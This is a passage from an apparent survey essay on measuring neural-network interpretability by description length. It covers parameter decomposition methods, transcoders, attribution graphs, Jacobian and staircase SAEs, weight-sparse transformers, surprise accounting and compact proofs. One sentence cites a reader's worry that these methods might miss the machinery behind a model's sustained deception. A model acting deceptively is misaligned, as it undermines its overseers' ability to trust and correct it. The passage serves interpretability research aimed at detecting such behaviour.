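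In another test, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron helped compute several of these functions. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components, because some always drop out of use during training, and obtained one for each of the 100 functions. The error rose only slightly when they removed half of the components at random but kept the ones for the active inputs, and rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second function.

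The last network computes the same functions with 25 neurons in each of two layers. APD found components that span both layers, although more of them mixed two functions.

The network with 50 neurons may not be a good test. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, it performs better than expected only because the path that carries the inputs past the neurons mixes them slightly, which adds an unintended mixing matrix to what the neurons have to learn. The network's advantage grows with the size of this matrix and disappears without it. The components still match the neurons that the original network uses for each input, but it is less clear that the network has 100 separate mechanisms to find.

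### What the receiver needs

In an online discussion of APD, a reader questioned the rank term in the ideal description length, because an attribution is one number per component, whatever the component's rank. Each active component should therefore take log₂ *C* + α bits, not log₂ *C* + α × rank. Without the rank term, however, the shortest description of every input uses a single component, the whole network. The reader suggested that one could add a penalty on rank as a separate preference for simplicity, though this would make the theory less unified.

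Bushnaq replied that the idea was to send a separate attribution for each rank-one piece, but agreed that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. Suppose Bob calculates the attributions and sends them to Alice. If Alice only wants to know which components to switch on, Bob could add up the attributions for each component before sending them. She must therefore be using the separate attributions for something other than running a smaller version of the network. Bushnaq suggested that she might be studying how the network arrived at certain outputs, and want the shortest summary she can unpack without much computation, but left the question open.

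The difficulty goes beyond the rank term. The friend who receives an SAE's latents wants the activations and has no other way to get them. Alice already has all the components, which sum to the original network, so if she also has the input, she can compute the output without a message from Bob. She still doesn't know which parts of the network mattered, and the number of bits Bob needs to tell her depends on what she plans to do with that information.

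*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later gave a partial answer, as part of a method for grouping components. It assumes a receiver who gets the explanation of one input without the dictionary, and so needs the entries of the active matrices. The number of bits needed to send these entries does grow with rank, but α then represents a penalty for inspecting a matrix rather than the precision of an attribution.

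### Random masks instead of attributions

APD took too much compute for anything but toy networks, because every component is as large as the whole network. It also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, including *k*, whose right value nobody would know in advance for a real network. And it relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed the method to address all three problems.

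Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which may outnumber its rows and columns. Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents because several may belong to one mechanism, but each is also a parameter component that is zero in all the other matrices. A rank-one piece takes far less memory to store than a full matrix of the same shape. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while two vectors with 3,840 numbers in total specify a rank-one piece of that shape.

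In place of attributions, small auxiliary networks learn to predict the causal importance *g* of each component on each input. This is a number from 0 to 1 that states how far the component can be removed without changing the output. On every training step, SPD multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with *g* = 1 always stays as it is, while one with *g* = 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. The network must still produce the original output. Predicting *g* = 1 for everything would achieve that trivially, so the loss also contains a penalty on the sum of the *g*'s, each raised to a power *p*.

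This resembles Hinton and van Camp's 1993 scheme, in which a weight needs no bits if the network works equally well whatever the weight's value. SPD likewise doesn't penalize a component on an input if the network works equally well whatever the component's strength, but it doesn't calculate any bits. Because all components have rank one, both terms of the ideal formula are proportional to the number of active components, so for a fixed *C* the sparsest description is again the shortest.

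Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected mechanisms in all three of APD's toy networks without shortening the components. They also succeeded on two harder networks: a deeper version of the multi-layer network, and a version of the five-feature network with an extra layer that copies its input. They already knew the mechanisms in all five networks, so they could tell which rank-one pieces belonged together.

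### An adversary and a price for frequent use

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* took the method to a language model. Its version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has five terms in its loss:

- the change in the output under random masks;
- the change in the output under masks that an adversary picks to make it as large as possible;
- the penalty on causal importance;
- a penalty on components that are important often;
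- a penalty on the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

VPD uses an adversary because random masks seldom find the worst combination. Without the adversary, the team found masks that affected only supposedly unimportant components but made the output worse than random guessing. But an unlimited adversary would be too strict. Each inactive part of a network adds a little noise, and an adversary could remove all the noise that pushes the output one way and keep the rest. VPD limits the adversary by making it reuse its choices across inputs instead of tailoring them to each one.

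The penalty on frequency discourages components that merge unrelated mechanisms. The rank constraint does not always prevent this, because two such mechanisms can sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix. In one theoretical construction, 64 mechanisms form groups of eight, and the sum of each group still has rank one. The penalty on importance does not favor separating the mechanisms in a group, because the merged component is active no more often than its parts are in total.

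VPD derives a reason from the precision with which the sender has to store each component. Let *N* be the number of token positions that use a component, and suppose that each of its entries takes *b* bits. The rounding error is then proportional to 2^(−b). It does no harm where the component is unimportant. At each position that uses the component, it changes the output by an amount proportional to the error raised to some power *n*. The total damage is therefore proportional to N × 2^(−nb), and keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires

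b > (1/n) log₂ N + constant.

If the damage grows with the square of the error, this is ½ log₂ *N* bits, the same as the classical result for a parameter fitted to *N* observations. The explanation of each position then pays for the precision of every component it uses, so a component's total cost grows in proportion to *N* log₂ *N*. Averaged over the *M* positions in a batch, the penalty is

(1/M) Σ N_c log₂(1 + N_c),

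where N_c adds up the causal importances of component *c*, each raised to the power *p*.

A batch in VPD has 64 × 512 = 32,768 positions. A component that is fully important at half of them contributes 0.5 × 14 = 7 to the frequency penalty. Two components that are each fully important at a quarter of them contribute a total of 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5. The ordinary penalty on importance is the same in both cases, so the frequency penalty favours splitting the first component into two.

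The derivation works only if the receiver needs the weights sent afresh for every position. If the sender transmits the dictionary once, as in an ordinary two-part code, splitting a component makes the dictionary longer, because it doubles the number of entries and saves only half a bit on each. Identifying the active components also takes more bits. An entropy code needs 1 bit per position for a component that is active half of the time, but 1.62 bits for two that are each active a quarter of the time. The penalty therefore depends on the same unsettled question about what Alice has and what she wants. According to the paper, the formula came largely from trial and error, with the argument from bits as some theoretical support.

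### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The network is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and neuron layers, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the rest, which convert tokens to vectors and back. It began with 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. At a typical position, 205 of these live components (about 2%) had an importance above zero. The second layer had 848 live components and used 19 at a time, while the last had 3,472 and used 92.

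The original network has a cross-entropy of 2.71 on new text, where lower means better predictions. The decomposed network's score depends on which components remain:

| Components kept | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute at which the original network did equally well |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
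| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The figure of 2.72 shows that the components add up almost exactly to the original weights, but it does not measure sparsity. The relevant figure for the 205-component explanation is 2.94. The difference of 0.23 is substantial, because the original network reached the same level after an eighth of its training. Much of what it learned later is missing from the short description, or depends on small contributions from components that count as unimportant. However, training never optimises this score, because components could easily do well on it without being robust to other masks.

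Naming the active components in all four layers takes 205 × log₂ 9,972, or about 2,720 bits per position. If the receiver already has the count and doesn't need the components in order, about 1,436 bits are enough. A receiver without the dictionary would also need the entries of 205 rank-one matrices. Each matrix has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, which makes at least about 315,000 in all. Even at one bit per number, the entries would take over a hundred times as many bits as the names. They amount to 1% to 3% of the numbers in the matrices that VPD decomposed, so the description is short compared with the network, but a person could hardly read it.

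### The comparison with transcoders

VPD is fairly compared only with methods that also describe computation, and transcoders are the obvious choice. They resemble SAEs, but they learn to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using a few active latents. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer of neurons, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replaced all four layers of neurons with transcoders at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose.

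Transcoder latents have no obvious one-to-one match with VPD components, so the comparison used three measures of sparsity. The first is the number of active units (latents or components) per module, where a module is a transcoder or a weight matrix. The second is the number of active units needed to reconstruct one layer's output, because VPD splits two matrices per layer and a cross-layer latent affects several layers. The third is the total number of parameters in the active units, which is the closest of the three to a count of bits. VPD gave better predictions than the transcoders at the same sparsity by all three measures.

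However, VPD had trained on the network's final output, while the transcoders had trained in the usual way, to match the activations at each layer. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. There are two ways of training them like this. Each transcoder can receive its input from the original network, or from the earlier transcoders, errors included. The increases in cross-entropy were as follows:

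| Source of each layer's input in the test | VPD | Per-layer transcoders trained the same way | Per-layer transcoders trained the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.32 to 0.42 | as low as 0.18 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Earlier replacements | 0.32 to 0.42 | as low as 0.32 | 2.9 to 3.5 |

Transcoders trained on inputs from the original network did badly when their inputs contained one another's errors, which caused the increase of 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained with the errors did badly on clean inputs, with an increase of 1.6 to 2.2, apparently because they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD's scores hardly depend on the test, because it uses parts of the real weights and was trained under many different masks.

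Transcoders with 32 active latents per layer get the best matched score, 0.18, and they still get 0.23 with 16. So if the aim is the shortest description that predicts the output under known conditions, transcoders do at least as well as VPD. The argument for VPD must therefore depend on its stability when conditions change.

### Larger networks

When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, it called parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. A reader doubted that the method would find the most important mechanisms, because it looks for components that matter on only a small share of tokens, and the machinery behind sustained deception, for example, might be active on many. The frequency penalty adds to this concern because it penalizes constantly active components most. But it doesn't eliminate them, since two of the components that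 the team studied, which help the network attend to the previous token, are active almost everywhere.

In September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) challenged VPD more directly in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applying it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's components scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while those from their own method scored 0.62. VPD's components also overlapped heavily. The average overlap between the tokens on which two components were active was 0.44, against 0.03 for their method. VPD needs careful tuning for each new network, so it might still work on a model of that size, but this one comparison is evidence against the claim that it is ready.

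Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone don't determine a decomposition, because a matrix can be split in many ways and only the activations show which pieces the network uses. Their method uses a single sparse code in which each latent stands for a direction in the activations, as in an SAE, and also switches on one rank-one piece of the weights. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations. Adding a similar local target to VPD improved its components, though not to the same level.

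This brings the second view much closer to the first, since one list of names now describes both the features and the weights. VPD requires that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unused ones be removable in any combination. But Cao and colleagues left out both requirements after finding that they had mixed or harmful effects. The requirements were supposed to rule out feature splitting, so without them a larger dictionary can again produce finer pieces than the network contains.

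## The third view: describe the graph of connections

A list of active latents or parameter components identifies the parts of a network that matter on an input, but doesn't show how they combine to produce the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the ultimate goal is a short description of the computational graph of a forward pass (one run of the network on one input), and calls a short description of the parameters used "merely a proxy measure" for that.

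The proxy could fail because it does not count the connections between components. Suppose an input uses 20 components in each of two consecutive layers. The description of the parameters has the same length whether each component in the second layer depends on one component in the first or on all 20, but a reader would have to follow 20 connections in one case and 400 in the other. The method's developers suspect that its training favours few interactions anyway, because it is hard to remove components in any combination if many of them interact, but their evidence is preliminary. On the third view, a description should count the connections as well as the components.

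### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph records how strongly each active unit influenced each later one on a particular input. A computational graph also contains the functions that turn the earlier values into the later ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines such a graph formally, with each hidden variable given by a known function of its parents and the input. These functions are enough to compute every variable, including the output, from the input. An attribution graph lacks them, so computing the output still requires the original network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents attribution graphs of its own components, and calls its explanations incomplete because such graphs leave out the functions that connect the nodes.

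The attributions can also be misleading. Attention uses a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into shares that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly the whole share, small changes in its score have almost no effect. A gradient-based attribution then makes the score look unimportant, although removing whatever produced it could change the result completely. The paper that presents those graphs uses gradients and acknowledges this as a further limitation.

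Some attribution graphs appear to recompute the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that replaces a model's layers of neurons with transcoders. The method also freezes the attention patterns, and the numbers that rescale the activations, at the values they had on the prompt. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because "error nodes" supply everything the transcoders do not capture. A sender would have to transmit the error nodes and the frozen values again for every prompt. In a similar method based on SAE latents, removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model.

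Sending a new graph for each token takes many more bits than sending one graph for all tokens. Suppose two layers have 65 active latents each. There are then 4,225 possible edges between them, of which perhaps 200 matter on a given token. Identifying those 200 takes about 1,160 bits, and giving each a strength at 8 bits takes another 1,600. The sender has to send all this again for the next token. The receiver also needs to know which latents are active at both layers to interpret the edges, so nearly all of these bits are added to the bits for the latents. A graph that holds for every token needs to be sent only once, and it can reduce the number of bits for the latents.

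### The cost of a graph

The classical code for graphs comes from data mining. Cook and Holder (1994), in *Substructure Discovery Using Minimum Description Length and Background Knowledge*, wanted a program to find repeated patterns in molecules, circuit diagrams and images. They described each graph in three parts. For *v* vertices and a shared table of *l* labels, the sender transmits:

1. The number of vertices and a label for each, which takes log₂ *v* + *v* log₂ *l* bits.
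2. The connections, as a table with one row per vertex. For row *i*, the sender states the number of connections, k_i, and then which vertices they lead to, which takes log₂ C(*v*, k_i) bits. Stating k_i takes log₂(*b*+1) bits, where *b* is the largest number in any row, and the sender transmits *b* itself once.
3. A label and one bit for the direction of each edge, which takes 1 + log₂ *l* bits per edge if no two vertices share more than one.

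In their example, a graph with six vertices, five edges and eight labels takes 20.6 bits for the vertices, 21.5 for the connections and 20 for the edge labels, or about 62 in all.

The formula for the number of bits needed to describe a row has the same form as the one for naming a set of active latents, so sparse connections save bits for the same reason as sparse activations. In a table with 25,000 columns, a row with 10 connections takes about 124 bits and a row with 100 takes about 936.

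Repeated patterns also shorten a graph's description. Cook and Holder's program looks for a pattern *S* that minimises L(S) + L(G given S), where each copy of the pattern in the graph *G* shrinks to a single vertex. This reduced the description of a rubber molecule from 372 bits to 95, but that of a piece of DNA only from 2,428 to 2,212. These figures somewhat overstate the savings, because the formula has no term for which atom inside a pattern an outside bond attaches to. Still, a network that used the same small circuit in many places would have a shorter description than its number of edges suggests.

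This code needs two changes to describe a neural network. Rounded weights replace the edge labels, and the sender must state how each node combines its inputs, but only once if all nodes follow the same rule. The shortest graph is also hard to find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a proof that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable, and points out that circuits aren't unique. For example, one can re-express the values at a hidden node in different coordinates and adjust the next function to undo the change. Both versions give the same output, but their description lengths may differ.

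### One code for nodes and edges

The sender must transmit the graph and what happens on each input. The joint code below covers both. It is an original construction from the pieces described so far, not a published result.

1. Send the dictionaries for all layers and the graph once.
2. For each token, send the active latents of the first layer and their strengths.
3. Let the receiver use the graph to predict the latents of the second layer, and send only what the prediction leaves open.
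4. Do the same for each later layer.

If z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents at successive layers, the total is

L(dictionaries) + L(graph) + Σ [L(z₁) + L(z₂ given z₁ and the graph) + L(z₃ given z₂ and the graph) + …],

where the sum runs over tokens. The graph's predictions take the form of probabilities, so confident and correct predictions leave almost nothing to send. In a transformer the latents can also depend on earlier tokens, and the graph then needs edges from those tokens as well.

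Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same idea within a single layer when they code "bird" only after "animal". An edge between layers works in much the same way. Suppose latent A in the first layer and latent B in the second are each active on 1% of tokens. Without an edge, stating whether B is active takes H(0.01), or about 0.081 bits per token. If B is active on 80% of the tokens where A is, a receiver who already has A needs only

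0.01 × H(0.8) + 0.99 × H(0.002) ≈ 0.028 bits.

The edge saves 0.053 bits per token. If describing it takes 37 bits, the total saving reaches that amount after about 700 tokens, and A is active on only about seven of them.

The same calculation works for a whole layer. Take two layers with the dimensions of the GPT-2 SAE, each with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active per token. Let every latent in the second layer have 10 incoming edges, or 250,000 in total. Each edge takes about 37 bits, 29 to name its two ends and 8 for its weight. Suppose that the graph predicts 80% of the second layer's bits. The number of edges and the 80% are invented for illustration.

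| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Latents of one layer, per token | 1,405 |
| Both layers without a graph, per token | 2,810 |
| Both layers with the graph, per token | 1,686 |
| Saving per token | 1,124 |
| The graph, sent once | 9.3 million |

After about 8,300 tokens, the graph has saved as many bits as it takes to describe. By then, each edge has saved an average of 1.7 bits every time its upstream latent was active. Over a million tokens, the graph makes the whole message 40% shorter, and its description takes up less than 1% of what remains. The dictionaries take the same number of bits with or without the graph.

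Describing the graph of connections lets us measure sparse activations and sparse connections in the same unit, bits. An extra edge is worth including if it shortens the description of the latents by more bits than it takes to describe the edge. An extra latent in the first layer adds bits on every token, but it can be worth including if it makes the second layer easier to predict. Whether a denser graph might give an even shorter total description is a separate question.

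The break-even point depends on the codes. Grouping the edges by downstream latent, as Cook and Holder do, avoids naming that latent for each edge. The graph then takes 5.1 million bits and breaks even after about 4,500 tokens. But the 1,405-bit baseline favors the graph, since naming the active latents as an unordered set would take only about 1,100 bits. Only savings that a code without edges can't achieve should count in the graph's favor.

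A more serious problem is that an edge shortens the joint code if it improves prediction, whether or not it is causal. If two latents in the first layer are always active together but the network uses only one of them, an edge from either saves the same number of bits. A graph of the network's actual computation must therefore include only influences that show up in the weights or in experiments that change the upstream latent.

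### Jacobian SAEs

Separately trained SAEs have no reason to produce latents with few connections between layers. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained two SAEs together, one on the input to a layer of neurons and one on its output. The Jacobian in the name is a table of slopes. Its entry J_ij is the rate at which output latent *i* changes as input latent *j* changes. Their loss is

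error of the input SAE + error of the output SAE + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|,

where *k* is the fixed number of active latents in each SAE and λ determines how strongly training favours small slopes.

With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full table would have about a trillion entries. But only the active latents matter on a given token, so with *k* = 32 there are at most 1,024 entries per token. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on the smallest model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

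They tested the method on three language models from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters. At a suitable λ, there were far fewer large slopes than with ordinary SAEs, while the network's predictions were only slightly worse and the latents scored about the same on an automated test of interpretability. At higher λ, the reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. As a control, they repeated the experiment on networks with random weights. In trained networks, the slopes were sparser and the extra penalty helped more, which suggests the sparsity partly reflects something the network learned.

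A slope describes only small changes, so a latent with a slope of zero could still have an effect if it changed a lot. To check this, Farnik and colleagues reduced input latents by 1, a large change given a median strength of 2.5. In 97.7% of cases the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly.

Of the terms in the joint code, L(graph) is the one this method comes closest to reducing, but the method penalises the connections on each token separately. Fifty connections that differ from token to token incur the same penalty as fifty that stay the same, although the unchanging graph would take far fewer bits to send. The linearity check changes one latent while the others keep their values on that token, so it doesn't show that a connection has the same strength on other tokens, as a graph sent once requires. The loss also has no term for how well a few edges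 predict the second layer, and the number of active latents is fixed in advance. Farnik and colleagues did not measure bits. Their penalty sums the sizes of the slopes, so ten slopes of 0.01 count the same as one of 0.1, even though naming ten edges takes far more bits.

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the trade-off in the joint code. They ranked the edges between two SAEs by importance, kept only the top *n*, and recomputed each downstream latent from the upstream latents still connected to it. They did this for many values of *n* and plotted how far the model's predictions moved from the originals against *n*. The area under this curve is low if a few edges are enough. It combines the number of edges with what they fail to predict, but it measures that failure at the model's output and counts edges instead of bits.

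On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better overall than ordinary SAEs. The gain came from the two middle layers, where Jacobian SAEs were 24% and 10% better. They were 14% worse in the last layer and several times worse in the first, although the first layer's scores were too small to affect the total much.

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains the dictionaries of all earlier layers plus a block of new latents, so a feature that passes through several layers unchanged can keep the same latent. Across whole transformer blocks, staircase SAEs scored 29% worse than ordinary SAEs on the area itself, but 63% better when the area was divided by the number of possible edges. Fillingham and colleagues consider the second comparison fairer because it accounts for the larger dictionaries.

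Description length supports the first comparison more than the second. In the last block, a staircase pair has 20 times as many possible edges as an ordinary pair, so the relative score divides its area by a number 20 times as large. With more edges to choose from, naming each one takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, more bits. But the joint code could also be shorter for staircase SAEs for reasons that neither score measures. The layers share most of their dictionary entries, and thousands of separate edges could be replaced by a single rule that a latent active in one layer is probably active in the next. In Fillingham and colleagues' experiments, 55% to 75% of the latents active at a layer came from earlier blocks of the dictionary.

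Another approach is to keep existing dictionaries and find the connections between their latents afterwards. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) does this with sparse regression, which finds a few latents that together predict another one. This method suits the third step of the joint code, but it can't change the latents to make the connections simpler.

The edges also depend heavily on the choice of dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares attribution graphs from SAEs that differ only in their random initialization. Matching each latent to its nearest counterpart reproduced 22% of the other graph, measured by the squared sizes of its entries. Allowing each latent to correspond to a combination of up to 32 others raised this to 57%. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the dictionaries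 divide up the same structure differently, but the combinations leave much of it unexplained. Two such SAEs probably have similar description lengths, so counting the bits for the latents would give little indication of which graph is right.

### Weight-sparse transformers

If the connections in an ordinary network are hard to simplify, one can instead train a network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

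One motive for training weight-sparse networks was that earlier graphs were hard to use. Circuits built from SAE latents could have hundreds of thousands of edges. Connections between transcoder latents were so noisy when averaged over all inputs that researchers had to draw clean circuits one prompt at a time. In a weight-sparse network, an edge is a nonzero weight, which is the same for every input.

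To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on it.

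The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. In a code like Cook and Holder's, specifying which 9 connections exist among the 12 nodes takes about 45 bits, and giving each connection an 8-bit weight adds 72 bits. The receiver also needs the rules for neurons and attention, which are the same for the whole model.

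A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the graph captures the computation. However, this circuit is less tidy than the first, because its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

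Weight sparsity reduces the L(graph) term of the joint code, and does so more directly than the Jacobian penalty. It also leaves no activation unpredicted, because the whole sparse network is a computational graph that determines every activation from the input. The small circuits, by contrast, reproduce the model's behaviour only on one task and only up to a chosen loss. Gao and colleagues come close to counting bits in a footnote, which states that specifying the nonzero weights takes on the order of L0 × log *N* bits, where L0 is here the number of nonzero weights and *N* the total number of weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 11.4 bits each, not counting their values. Gao and colleagues use the formula only to explain why a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can do more. They do not calculate a description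 length, and they measure interpretability by the number of edges in a circuit.

The method does little to shorten the part of the code that describes the latents. At a point in the network with 2,048 channels, 512 can be active, and specifying which ones takes about 1,660 bits, compared with 648 for the 65 active latents of the GPT-2 SAE. A receiver who runs the graph doesn't need these bits, but a person following what happens on one input still has to track the activations.

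Fewer edges may also mean that each activation carries more information. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each activation in their circuits with one of two values. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, which also had larger circuits. Some nodes in the sparser models use several levels. One in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A description that uses fewer bits for connections can therefore need more bits for activation strengths, which a count of edges would miss.

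A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging for the third view because it means a reader can make sense of single edges as well as the whole circuit.

The biggest drawback is that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of ordinary models. To explain an existing model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce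 the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

A sender could use such a pair to describe the ordinary model by first transmitting the sparse graph and the bridges, then the translation errors on each token. Gao and colleagues penalised these errors in training but did not convert them into bits, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary model's computation the sender could avoid transmitting by using the sparse graph.

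## The fourth view: charge for what the explanation fails to predict

Any description gets shorter if the sender leaves more out, so a bit count needs a rule about errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a fixed tolerance, but an explanation then scores no better for being more accurate than required, however few bits the extra accuracy takes. On the fourth view, the count should also include the explanation's errors, or the work needed to check that it is right.

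### Surprise accounting

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed measuring an explanation and its failures in the same unit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences in the network that the explanation relies on. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation assigns to what the network does. Together they have the same form as a two-part code, with the explanation as the model.

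ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
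|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, which reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

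The two halves have related patterns of NOT gates. Where one half negates one of the eight inputs, the other doesn't, and at every later point either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. Checking this takes 15 yes/no comparisons, at one bit each. The two halves should then disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The last seven comparisons show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. No surprise remains, because "A or not A" is always true.

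The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to state and saves 15.08 bits. Someone who added one observation at a time could easily discard it as useless, even though it makes up most of the best explanation. This could be a problem for ARC's suggestion of finding explanations by gradient descent, which also improves them in small steps.

A fixed tolerance would rank these explanations differently. If an explanation only had to give the right output a probability of 0.75, the one-bit explanation would win and the other 22 bits would be unnecessary. Under surprise accounting, the value of accuracy depends on the number of inputs. The NOT pattern saves 0.059 bits per input, so it reduces the total number of bits only after about 255 inputs.

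Ordinary MDL would also give a different answer here. If the data were the 256 inputs and their outputs, the best model would be "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits but leaves out the circuit. Surprise accounting is meant to explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. The number of bits depends on what the reader expected beforehand. The OR gate takes one bit only if the reader thought AND and OR were equally likely and ruled out every other gate. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would take two. Nobody has yet found a principled way to choose these expectations for a real network.

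Surprise accounting suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it to get the bottom half, which involved 23 binary choices. Since the explanation also takes 23 bits, there is no reason to expect a shorter one.

ARC's *AlgZoo* later applied this test to very small trained networks. It counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. One of the networks has 10 weights and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC's explanation takes about 40 bits:

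- 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights;
- 4 for which of two slopes is larger in each of four regions;
- 22 for two pairs of slopes that agree to within one part in 2,048.

Training probably had to supply about that much, because the network would make more errors if the slopes were less equal. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights too. It has not managed to understand one with 432 weights, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The language model that VPD decomposed has about 155,000 times as many weights as that network.

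### Compact proofs

You can prove how accurate a network is without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. Understanding the network should make a shorter proof possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure explanations. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights that gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The paper measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

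They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. They work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

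| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the model's split into separate paths from input to output to show that if the model gets the simplified versions of an input right, it must also get the input right. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof doesn't have to treat each small number separately.

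The amount of compute saved grows quickly with the size of the task. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the training compute of GPT-3. The second strategy guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

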